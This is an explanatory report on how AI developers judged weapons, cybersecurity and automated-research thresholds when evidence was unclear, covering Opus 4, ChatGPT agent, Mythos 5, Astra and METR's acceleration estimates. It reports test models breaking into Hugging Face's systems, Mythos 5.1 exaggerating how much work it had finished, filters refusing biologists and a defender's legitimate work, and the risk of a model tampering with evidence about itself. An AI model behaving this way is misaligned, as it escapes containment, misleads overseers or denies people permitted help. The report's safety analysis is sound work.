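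One reply developers have given to this kind of criticism is that some details need to stay secret. Anthropic withholds some thresholds and results for weapons tests because they are sensitive, but shares its complete assessment with the outside groups that test its models before release. It also keeps details of its threat models private to avoid encouraging misuse. Developers have good reason not to publish some numbers, since an attacker could learn from a precise threshold which steps a model is good at. But the need for secrecy doesn't justify leaving a number undecided, because a developer could give it to an outside evaluator before the test and let the evaluator confirm afterwards that nobody had changed it.

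Anthropic also says that AI is developing too fast for it to say in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, so it asks developers to make a strong overall argument for safety instead. Its own testing supports this, since models passed the virology boundary before it could separate dangerous models from harmless ones. But a developer can always find reasons why a high score is less alarming than it looks, and if no number was fixed beforehand, outsiders cannot tell whether the developer would have accepted any score, however high.

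OpenAI's approach partly addresses the problem. The company commits to a numerical threshold but treats it as indicative, so the Safety Advisory Group can still decide that a model scoring above it is safe. Outsiders benefit from this only if OpenAI publishes the threshold with the score and explains any decision to set the result aside. Anthropic did both for the Opus 4 uplift trial, so readers can see that the trial's upper threshold was unreachable.

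## What have developers done when they could not rule danger out?

A developer with an inconclusive result still has to decide whether to release the model and how strong its safeguards should be. Anthropic and OpenAI made four well-documented decisions of this kind between May 2025 and September 2026. Each time, the developer added safeguards that the evidence did not clearly require. Only one of the four cases, OpenAI's doubt about Astra, ended in a firm finding.

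### Claude Opus 4

Before it had results for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic decided to give the model stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, even if nobody had shown they were necessary. Its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the threshold for help with weapons to need only ordinary safeguards, but its improvement on the proxy tasks led Anthropic to plan for more. Anthropic wanted the stronger safeguards working before they became essential, and it expected the first version to need fixing.

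Testing increased the concern about Opus 4. Besides its result in the uplift trial, the model clearly outperformed 3.7 Sonnet on some proxy tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. In May 2025, Anthropic released it with the stronger safeguards but said it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 required them.

The main safeguard was a set of language models that filtered questions and answers in real time, blocking a narrow range of material on weapons. Anthropic thought most of the danger lay in long projects that need repeated help, so it aimed the filters at universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that reliably get past a model's defenses. It did not try to block single facts that anyone can look up. It rewarded outsiders for finding jailbreaks and planned to strengthen the filters within days or weeks of each discovery.

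Anthropic also put more than 100 security controls around the model's files. One of them limits how fast data can leave the company's computers. The files are very large, so a thief would need a long time to copy them out at that speed, which would give Anthropic a better chance of noticing.

These protections had gaps. At first, the filters covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. Anthropic revealed a larger gap in its Risk Report of August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters did not run from May 2025 until April 2026 on the platforms where contractors give feedback on the models. Roughly 50,000 people had this unfiltered access, with about 2,700 exchanges each. A paid contractor is less likely to be planning an attack than a random member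 of the public, but 50,000 people is a large group to exempt from a precaution meant to stop rare attackers.

Opus 4's safeguards placed little burden on ordinary users. Anthropic expected computing costs to rise moderately and false alarms to occur in only a narrow range of conversations. Trusted customers could get exemptions from the safeguards.

Anthropic said it would keep testing Opus 4 and might remove the protections if the model was below the threshold. More than fifteen months later, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic still found it hard to say whether even this model, which was much stronger, had passed the threshold for known weapons. It described its treatment of earlier models as conservative.

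### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse the web, run code and carry out tasks for the user. OpenAI says that in June 2025, when its models were approaching the High threshold for biology, it announced plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and work with outside experts.

OpenAI defines High capability in biology as being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In the system card for ChatGPT agent, it wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this, but it treated the model as High anyway. The safeguards included a fast filter that picked out conversations about biology and a slower reasoning model that checked whether the answers were dangerous.

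The restrictions mainly hindered biologists whose ordinary questions resemble an attacker's. In August 2025 OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High for the same reason, and it announced a program to give vetted life scientists less restricted versions of both models.

OpenAI labeled ChatGPT agent "High in biology" as a precaution, whereas Anthropic applied the safeguards to Opus 4 without classifying it. Users would hardly have noticed the difference, but a precautionary label is easy to misread later, because someone who sees it can't tell whether OpenAI found the ability or just couldn't rule it out.

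### Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic had to judge the model behind Mythos 5 and Fable 5 against two weapons thresholds. Its *System Card* (2026) for the pair treats the model as over the threshold for known weapons and places it under the one for novel weapons. The company added protections against both kinds of weapon.

The test results for known weapons were mixed. Mythos 5 scored 77% and 91% on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers anything above 80% notable, and 56% on the Virology Capabilities Test, well above the experts' average. It produced workable designs for DNA that would get past suppliers' screening for only 2 of 10 target pathogens. These scores had little influence on the decision. Anthropic said it would class a model this strong as over the threshold "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary", so it now started by assuming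 the doubt that had been a reason for caution with Opus 4.

The risk from novel weapons was harder to judge. Two of the tests came from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company. In the first, a participant gets a set of RNA sequences, each with a score for some unexplained property, and must predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that score as high as possible. Dyno had given this test to 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. On average, Mythos 5 beat at least three quarters of them at design and nine tenths at prediction, and one of its eight attempts produced a better design than any of theirs.

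In the second test, models had to predict which of 1,000 altered shells of a harmless virus would assemble properly. Mythos 5 did best of the models Anthropic compared. Some versions of the test came with training data from a different strain of the virus, and older models did worse with this data than without it. Mythos 5 did about as well either way, which Anthropic took as a sign of better scientific judgment. Anthropic counted this result, the rice exercise and the views of its expert testers as the strongest evidence that the model had reached the threshold.

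Anthropic weighed this against the model's lack of original ideas and its poor strategic judgment. Mythos 5 sometimes carried out plans even after detecting flaws in them. Nobody had tested in a laboratory whether its designs would work. Anthropic also gave the high scores less weight because AI tends to do worse in real work than on tests, and because people need a lot of expertise to get the best out of a model.

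That discount is the weakest part of the argument. Anthropic says it knows the effect best from software engineering and gives no measurement for biology. A developer could also apply the same discount to any model, however strong.

Anthropic called its verdict "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and rated the risk of novel weapons as low, but higher than for any earlier model. Its August 2026 Risk Report, which covers models up to July 15, kept the rating at low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog ai.rud.is, calls the uncertainty around that rating substantial.

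Anthropic added filters on advanced biology to Fable 5 but kept the security around the model's files at the level it had introduced for Opus 4, despite the risk of theft by a state. It said that better defenses against such theft were in development. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as "near the border", and under the stricter rule that applied to Opus 4, such a model would probably have counted as over the threshold. In 2026 the company judged Mythos 5 to be under the threshold and then chose which precautions to add. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* cites this case as evidence that developers make many of their real decisions before a model clearly crosses a threshold.

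The safeguards on Fable 5 hindered users far more than those on Opus 4 had. At launch, the filter flagged almost every question about biology, including ones about symptoms and medical test results. People using Anthropic's apps got an answer from an older model instead, but programmers using the developer interface got a refusal unless they had set up a substitute model.

On August 7, two months after the launch, Anthropic loosened the filter and reported that it was now triggered about 85% less often on biology. By the new standard, most of the earlier interventions had been unnecessary. Fable 5 still passed questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, so scientists could not use it for professional biology or drug development.

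Anthropic's defense is that it would otherwise have had to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while it refined the filter. This is a fair argument, since most people never ask Fable 5 about biology, but the decision disadvantaged biologists and patients so that everyone else could have access earlier. Anthropic has since opened a Life Sciences Verification Program, which lets professionals use its models with looser biology filters.

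The doubt about novel weapons remains. On September 1 Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 under the threshold too and kept the same filters. Two chemists rated the new model's help as equal to that of Mythos 5, while a third gave it zero. A panel that small and divided can't settle a close case. Anthropic still limits the model's successor to vetted organizations because of its abilities in biology and cybersecurity, according to the company's page *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

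Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) offers a little evidence on misuse. It describes notable cases that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, some of them in biology. The only case involving Fable or Mythos models was an attempt to copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. This is consistent with the safeguards having worked, but Fable 5 had been out for less than three months by the end of that period, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it noticed.

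### Astra and the doubt of August 7

On the night of August 6, 2026, after several days of internal tests and some assessments by experts, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra. It announced this the next day. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only High.

A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold if it can break into many hardened systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI did not say on August 7 which of the two abilities it suspected.

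The company treated Astra much as it would have if it had found the model dangerous. It paused all internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection for the model's files. It began monitoring Astra's reasoning and actions wherever the model worked as an agent, including during training. It also planned to have government agencies and selected safety organizations test the model.

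Work that met the new requirements could continue, so the halt was only partial. By August 18, some training and testing of Astra met them, but OpenAI reported that a significant number of projects were still waiting. It was moving safety research to the new systems first.

When OpenAI's monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

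Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggested that OpenAI could be the first leading developer to commit to slowing one of its own models because of cybersecurity. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the government voluntarily.

### Two pauses in one summer

OpenAI had already paused other work that summer after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. OpenAI's *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* identifies the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both with refusals weakened for the test. Astra was not involved. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* that OpenAI learned of the break-in a week after it happened and has since deactivated the unreleased model.

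News reports often treated the two pauses as one, but the table lists them separately. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results.

| | Pause after the Hugging Face incident | Pause after the doubt about Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | OpenAI's systems had failed to contain its models | Astra might have Critical capability |
| What stopped | At first, research runs that could execute code or reach the internet; then two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release, including some training of Astra | Internal work with Astra that lacked the stricter controls |
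| What had to happen before work resumed | OpenAI had to isolate its research systems better and monitor more of them | Each project had to meet the stricter controls |

OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which was for future versions of Astra, and gave both the incident and the doubt as reasons for slowing down. It restarted that run on August 28, four days before it announced its finding on Astra, and was still holding back some smaller experiments.

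OpenAI's statements did not always distinguish the two-week pause from the hold on its largest run. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported them together. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI told reporters on August 18 that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Two weeks later, a spokesperson told Forlini that Astra was delayed because everything had stopped after Hugging Face and OpenAI then took extra time.

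Only OpenAI's pause over Astra is evidence of how a developer treats an unclear capability. After Hugging Face, OpenAI was responding to an accident, as most companies would. But the pause came only weeks after that accident, which had shown what a less capable model could do, so nobody can know whether OpenAI would have been as cautious about Astra without it.

### How OpenAI settled the question

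OpenAI first had to deal with Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The company suspected contamination, and the test was saturated in any case.

So OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. All were in V8, the software that runs the code of web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while producing much less text.

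Twenty flaws in a single program are a small sample. The more convincing evidence is that Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test, which OpenAI had not set out to measure. OpenAI then began reporting these flaws to the software's maintainers. Contamination does not explain this result, because Astra could not have memorized flaws that were not yet known.

Experts then tested Astra on a browser and an operating system with strong protections. It found several previously unknown flaws and turned them into working attacks on both. On September 1, OpenAI concluded from all this evidence that Astra met the Critical threshold, making it the first model OpenAI had placed at that level.

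These results clearly show that Astra could break into some hardened systems. The threshold requires "many" such systems, and OpenAI's announcement gave only a few examples, although browsers and operating systems are among the best-defended software most people use. OpenAI had to judge that success on these systems would carry over to others.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports slightly different results from an outside test by Irregular, a security-testing company formerly called Pattern Labs. Astra succeeded in 100% of simulated network attacks, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In finding and exploiting flaws, Astra scored 100% and Sol 85%. Astra was no better at avoiding detection (52% against 51%). Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets".

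Irregular and OpenAI may both be right. They probably tested different targets, and they may not agree on what counts as "hardened" or "fully hardened". Success is also stronger evidence than failure here, since weak elicitation could explain the failures. Still, Irregular's results alone would have left Astra in the gray zone.

OpenAI released Astra on September 3, two days after announcing that it had reached the highest level in the company's framework. OpenAI could release it that soon because it had been building the safeguards since August 7, when it was still unsure whether Astra had reached that level. If it had waited for proof before starting, the release would have come weeks later, or the safeguards would have been weaker.

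The case for release therefore rested on the safeguards. In tests designed to trick the model into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face incident with decoy targets. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after the decoys in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

These are good results, but at 91.5%, about one request in twelve still got past the model's own refusals, so OpenAI relies on separate filters to catch those requests.

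### What Astra's safeguards cost its users

The first consequence was a delay, which an OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini lasted some weeks. Even after the delay, only a small group of testers, including the US government and organizations that protect critical infrastructure, got Astra's most advanced cybersecurity features. OpenAI planned to open these features to more defenders later through a program called Daybreak Blue.

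For everyone else, OpenAI warned that its monitors might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. People using ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding tool could review a paused action and let the model continue, but for customers who had built Astra into their own software, the task would stop. OpenAI said it expected more of this disruption at launch than it ultimately wanted.

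Such caution had already hindered a defender in July. While Hugging Face was fighting off OpenAI's models, it asked Anthropic's models for help, but they refused because the work looked like an attack. Forlini reports that Hugging Face had to use an open-source Chinese model instead. The safeguards on the American models did not stop the attack, but they made it harder to investigate.

These restrictions also cost OpenAI some sales in defensive cybersecurity, which it regards as a critical source of revenue. That makes the Critical verdict more believable. But the verdict could also help OpenAI, because a company that sells security tools can benefit from a reputation for having the most capable model.

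### What OpenAI kept private

An obvious complaint about the August 7 announcement is that outsiders could not check it. OpenAI published the threshold and its verdict, but not the scores, a description of the tests or the experts' findings. Readers could not tell whether OpenAI had only a slight doubt about Astra or whether Astra had already broken into several systems.

OpenAI had a good reason to withhold the attack methods in this case, because a detailed description of a successful attack helps attackers until the software's makers have repaired the flaws. But it could have published the number of systems tested or the share of attempts that succeeded, since neither figure would have helped anyone break in.

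OpenAI disclosed much more over the following weeks. On September 1 it outlined the contamination problem, the new test and the experts' results, but did not name the browser or the operating system. It published the system card on September 3.

Six days later OpenAI revised the card to explain which alignment tests it had built after training the model, and how the decoy test related to the training and the Hugging Face incident. These details matter because a model may do well on a test that resembles its training and behave worse elsewhere. On September 22 OpenAI added Astra's results on updated versions of some alignment tests. The revisions helped outsiders judge the model's behavior, but added nothing about how OpenAI had decided that the model's cybersecurity capability was Critical.

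The same complaint applies to Anthropic's decisions. Anthropic published far more about Mythos 5 than OpenAI did about Astra on August 7, but the public version of its August Risk Report is redacted. MCNAIR also had only public evidence for its outside review of the verdict on Mythos 5.1.

### Did precaution become the norm?

Astra's case took 25 days to move from doubt to a finding, and none of the biology cases has reached one.

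| Model and danger | Start of the doubt | First response | Later finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, known weapons | May 2025 | Stronger safeguards, no verdict | None; newer models treated as over the threshold by default |
| ChatGPT agent, biology | July 2025 | Treated as High | None in the following month, when GPT-5 got the same treatment |
| Claude Mythos 5, novel weapons | June 2026 | Judged under the threshold, with extra filters | Same judgment for Mythos 5.1 in September |
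| Astra, cybersecurity | August 7, 2026 | Work paused until it met stricter controls | Over the threshold on September 1 |

Astra's case moved quickly because testers can settle a doubt about cybersecurity by attacking real software on their own computers, where success is easy to see and harms nobody. Biologists can't run the equivalent test, so a doubt about biology may last for as long as the model is in use.

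Taking precautions also gives a developer less reason to find out whether a model is dangerous. Anthropic says that once it has the safeguards for a threshold in place, it may analyze in less detail whether a model has crossed it. This is a sensible use of staff time, but governments, and developers who give their models away without filters, still need to know whether a model is dangerous.

No developer in these cases later concluded that a model had been harmless and removed its safeguards, although Anthropic had explicitly kept that option for Opus 4. Anthropic loosened Fable 5's filter because the filter had become more accurate, not because the model seemed less dangerous. The restrictions have also broadened, from a narrow set of questions about weapons in 2025 to nearly all of biology at Fable 5's launch.

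Anthropic and OpenAI now routinely add safeguards when they cannot rule danger out, but pausing has not become normal practice. Anthropic dropped its earlier commitment to pause in February 2026. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic responded to OpenAI's pause by saying its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehavior that might make such a pause necessary. That reply was not very convincing, because Anthropic had recently found that its models had broken into real systems during tests.

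Developers also take precautions where they have no threshold. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, yet the company restricts the cybersecurity features of its strongest models. Cyber risk was also the biggest cause of changes in its August Risk Report, according to the commentary on ai.rud.is. Without a threshold, Anthropic can respond more flexibly and never has to announce that it cannot rule a danger out, but outsiders get no statement like the one OpenAI made on August 7.

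In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the same document, Mowshowitz says he no longer takes such policies literally. He expects a developer to act when a model is obviously risky but technically under a threshold, and to find a way around the threshold when a model is technically over it but seems harmless. Anthropic's treatment of Mythos 5 fits the first expectation, and none of these four cases tests the second. Mowshowitz thinks developers should honor a threshold even when the model seems harmless and doing so puts them at a real disadvantage, because they are most likely to find excuses when they are rushing to release a model.

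## How is the automation of AI research judged?

Developers have more reason to avoid finding that a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research than any other threshold, because they are trying to build that ability. Anthropic would gain a great deal from a model that can do an AI researcher's work, whereas it doesn't want Claude to be good at making weapons. The ability is also unusually hard to test, because research combines coding, planning, judgment and luck, and no single task covers all of these.

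Automated AI research harms nobody directly, but developers treat it as dangerous because it could speed up everything else. Anthropic warns that it could make weapons capabilities and the other threats in its policy develop so quickly that safeguards that take months to build might not be ready in time for the models that need them. Models might also do much of the research behind the company's risk assessments, which would let a model with bad aims tamper with the evidence about itself. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of models builds a better one faster than the last did.

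### Three companies' thresholds

Anthropic's threshold also covers fields such as energy, robotics and weapons development, but for now the company tests only AI research, where it expects models to be strongest and easiest to assess. A model meets the threshold if it satisfies either of two conditions. The table compares these conditions with the levels in OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework.

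| Developer | Level | What a model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Replacement | Fully substitute for all the company's research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost |
| Anthropic | Acceleration | Double the pace of AI progress, for reasons plausibly due to automation |
| OpenAI | High | Help as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
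| OpenAI | Critical | Work as a superhuman research scientist, or produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |
| Google DeepMind | Acceleration | Speed up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates |
| Google DeepMind | Automation | Fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost |

The companies' thresholds differ widely. OpenAI's Critical level requires progress at five times the old speed, while Anthropic's threshold is twice the normal pace and Google DeepMind gives no number. OpenAI's High level is probably the easiest to reach. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic adds to its main codebases. That sounds much like the work of a capable engineering assistant,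 so a model could plausibly reach OpenAI's High level but not Anthropic's threshold.

If Anthropic crossed the line, it would also have to get an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report. It has promised to delay development if it clearly leads its competitors at that point, until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

### Why twice the progress means an 81-fold gain

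Anthropic compares the pace of progress with the rate it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. The pace has to be double both rates.

Its policy gives an example of doubled progress. Suppose that in a normal year a developer uses 3 times as much computing power and its training methods become 3 times as efficient, for a 9-fold gain. Two normal years would give an 81-fold gain. Doubled progress means making that 81-fold gain in one year, rather than an 18-fold gain.

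Doubling researchers' output would not be enough to double the pace of AI progress, because researchers mostly improve efficiency, while computing power depends on chips and money. Normally, efficiency and computing power each triple in a year, for a total gain of 9-fold. If AI helped researchers improve efficiency 9-fold in a year and computing power still tripled, the total gain would be 27-fold, which normally takes a year and a half. Doubling the pace would require an 81-fold gain. If computing power still tripled, researchers would have to improve efficiency 27-fold in a year, which normally takes three years.

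Doubling output may not double the rate at which efficiency improves, because experiments still take time and computing power. A discussion of a post by Kwa, a METR researcher, describes a similar limit. If programming takes up half of a job and nothing can speed up or replace the other half, even instant programming can at most double a person's output.

### Who or what caused the speed-up?

A developer could also reach 81-fold by spending more. If it used 27 times as much computing power and efficiency improved at the usual 3-fold rate, progress would double without any automation. Anthropic would not count this doubling. In practice, though, a company hires people, buys chips and improves its models in the same year, and it can't rerun the year without the models to see what they contributed.

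Anthropic sets a fairly low standard of proof for the cause of the doubling. It has to be "plausible" that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to automation, so the company could not deny reaching the threshold merely by pointing out that its staff had grown too.

In the July 2026 revision, Anthropic settled a different case in its own favor. If progress would have halved because the easy ideas had run out, but AI tools doubled it and so kept the pace unchanged, Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be crossed, because the trend might continue rather than accelerate. That makes sense if the aim is to catch the start of a runaway process. But the company's research would by then depend heavily on AI, and progress could jump if whatever was slowing it down went away. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

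### Tests that models have outgrown

Anthropic used to rely on suites of research tasks, such as making a piece of code run faster, and compared models' scores with those of skilled people. Recent models have beaten the best human scores on many of these tasks. The suites are therefore saturated, and Anthropic did not run them for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026.

One replacement is CoBench, which uses problems that Anthropic's engineers have solved. For each problem, the model gets a snapshot of the company's code, logs and internal messages from before the solution and has to find the root cause. Another model grades the answer. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower. A weakness of the test is that Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Claude Opus 5, although Anthropic's impression was that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat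 more useful for this kind of work.

METR's best-known metric, the 50% time horizon, is a more general measure. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on a range of tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In March 2025, the best models had a horizon of about an hour.

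*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026, public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A 27-hour task would take a person more than three working days, but a model with that horizon fails about half the time on tasks of that length, so it would not be a reliable research colleague.

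Longer horizons make the next measurement more expensive because people must be timed on longer tasks. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the cost of 50 new tasks of 32 hours each. With two people per task, that is 3,200 hours of specialist work, which would easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the cost of designing the tasks. At the current pace, a model that could do half of these tasks would arrive within about a month of one with a 27-hour horizon.

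Tasks that need judgment are even harder, because nobody can score them automatically. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are the best reasons to think AI can't yet replace a research team. Developers train models heavily on tasks whose answers can be checked, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

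The more AI research depends on judgment, the more that weakness holds it back. METR suspects that a significant part of the research needs judgment, because real experiments give slower and more expensive feedback than most tests.

### Asking the staff

Anthropic also surveyed 18 of its own staff, mostly heavy users, about Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The median estimate was a doubling of productivity, and the mean was more than a tripling. In *wunan's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, one commenter did not believe these figures because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. A 2025 METR experiment is good evidence of this tendency, since its 16 experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools are far better now, but people may be no better at judging their own speed.

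In its early 2026 survey for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked 16 participants whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better software around it, and reported that none of them thought so. Even if the 16 were a random sample of staff, as many as 17% of staff could have disagreed without any of them being in the sample.

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's use of the survey and concluded that it gave little evidence about the level of risk. METR criticized the sample size, the framing and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. It also said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a lot before fully automating it. METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but based this on later evidence, including its own tests.

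In April 2026 Anthropic asked technical staff how much more productive Claude Mythos Preview made them than having no AI at all. The geometric mean, an average that gives less weight to extreme answers, was around 4 times, but Anthropic estimated that overall progress had sped up by less than 2 times. Both figures can be right, because progress may speed up less than researchers' output does. If the pace of progress rose with the square root of output, for example, a fourfold increase in output would exactly double it. For Anthropic's estimate to hold, the pace must rise more slowly than that, or staff must have overestimated their gains, as METR suspects.

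Staff judgment is still useful because staff see the model fail at work that isn't in any benchmark. They noticed, for example, that Mythos 5.1 often stated guesses as facts when they were easy to check, exaggerated how much it had finished, and repeated actions that weren't working. An outsider with a few days' access could easily miss these failures.

But the staff are few, their employer is asking, and their answers affect whether the company can carry on as planned. Anthropic recently went public, so some may also have money at stake. People may also be slow to conclude that a machine could do their job. Staff may also exaggerate their own productivity, which would bias the result the other way by making the model look closer to the threshold. I would trust staff more on what the model gets wrong than on how much faster it makes them.

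Anthropic replies that it bases its verdict mainly on extensive daily use, not on surveys. In that use, Mythos 5.1 did not seem close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. Anthropic also tracks the overall pace of progress. Evidence from daily use still relies on staff judgment, as surveys do. The pace of progress is better evidence because Anthropic can measure it without asking anyone how productive they feel.

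### Is Anthropic moving twice as fast?

METR had unusually close access when it assessed the pace of AI research at Anthropic. Its staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026, reviewed internal data and held about fifteen interviews. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's results, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to remove information that could speed up other developers.

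The main measure was the Anthropic ECI, a single score that combines results from many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, which includes Anthropic's threshold of 2. Other ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

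METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, and thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's figures in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. That is less than double, but Anthropic's threshold does not require AI to account for the whole doubling.

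Anthropic had read the same index differently in September. It thought Mythos Preview had been a one-time jump that moved the trend line up without making it steeper. For example, a score that normally rises 10 points a year might jump by an extra 9 in the first year. That 19-point rise would look like 1.9 times the normal pace, but the average pace would fall to 1.45 times normal after two years and 1.3 times after three. More time would show whether Anthropic is right, but the threshold is supposed to give an early warning.

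Anthropic was also less certain in private than in public. In August it publicly described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible, although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. That seems right, because a reader of the public version would have thought the model was comfortably below the threshold.

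### The latest verdicts

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Both can be true because the threshold is meant to come before the danger is large.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, four days after METR published its findings, and again decided that its model had not crossed the threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts Anthropic's decision on biology but strongly objects to this one, citing METR's estimate of 1.9.

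Anthropic has a stronger case on replacement than on acceleration. METR (2026) tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 and found it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. The acceleration condition is much closer to being met. On the public evidence, the model is in the gray zone, so "not crossed" is too confident.

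The other two companies' verdicts are less informative. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, but its safety overview gives no rating for self-improvement. Google DeepMind judged in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had reached neither of the company's levels for AI research, but Gemini 4 has since replaced that model.

Delay matters more for this threshold than for the others. Anthropic admits that its indicators lag and that it would struggle to measure very recent acceleration. Lifland and colleagues now expect that by some point in 2027 a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. If they are right, a measure that needs a year of data might not confirm that the threshold was crossed until after the models had taken over the research.

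## Which decision rule should apply when the evidence is unclear?

METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold for automated AI research, but Anthropic decided that they had not. Two people can agree that a model has a 40% chance of having crossed a threshold and still disagree about what to do. They need a decision rule to get from a probability to an action. Economists, philosophers and lawyers have proposed several, and the choice of action is hardest when nobody can put a number on the probability.

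### Expected cost

Suppose extra safeguards cost *c* and would prevent a loss of *L* if the model is dangerous. If the probability of danger is *p*, going without them has an expected cost of *p* × *L*. The safeguards are worth having when that is more than *c*, or in other words when

*p* > *c*/*L*

Weather forecasters call this the cost-loss model. A fruit grower who can pay $1,000 to protect a $50,000 crop from frost should do so whenever the chance of frost is above 2%, even though the money will be wasted on most of those nights.

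Suppose *c* is 20 and *L* is 1,000 for an AI model, so the cut-off is again 2%. Before testing, the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous. Its test flags 90% of dangerous models and 30% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models like this one, 100 would be dangerous and 900 safe. The test would flag 90 of the dangerous models and 270 of the safe ones, so a flagged model has a 25% chance of being dangerous (90 out of 360). It would pass 10 dangerous models and 630 safe ones, so a model that passes has about a 1.6% chance of being dangerous. That is below the cut-off, so if the model passes, the developer can rely on baseline protection, the ordinary safeguards that all its models get.

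A flagged model is still three times as likely to be safe as dangerous, but the developer should add the safeguards anyway.

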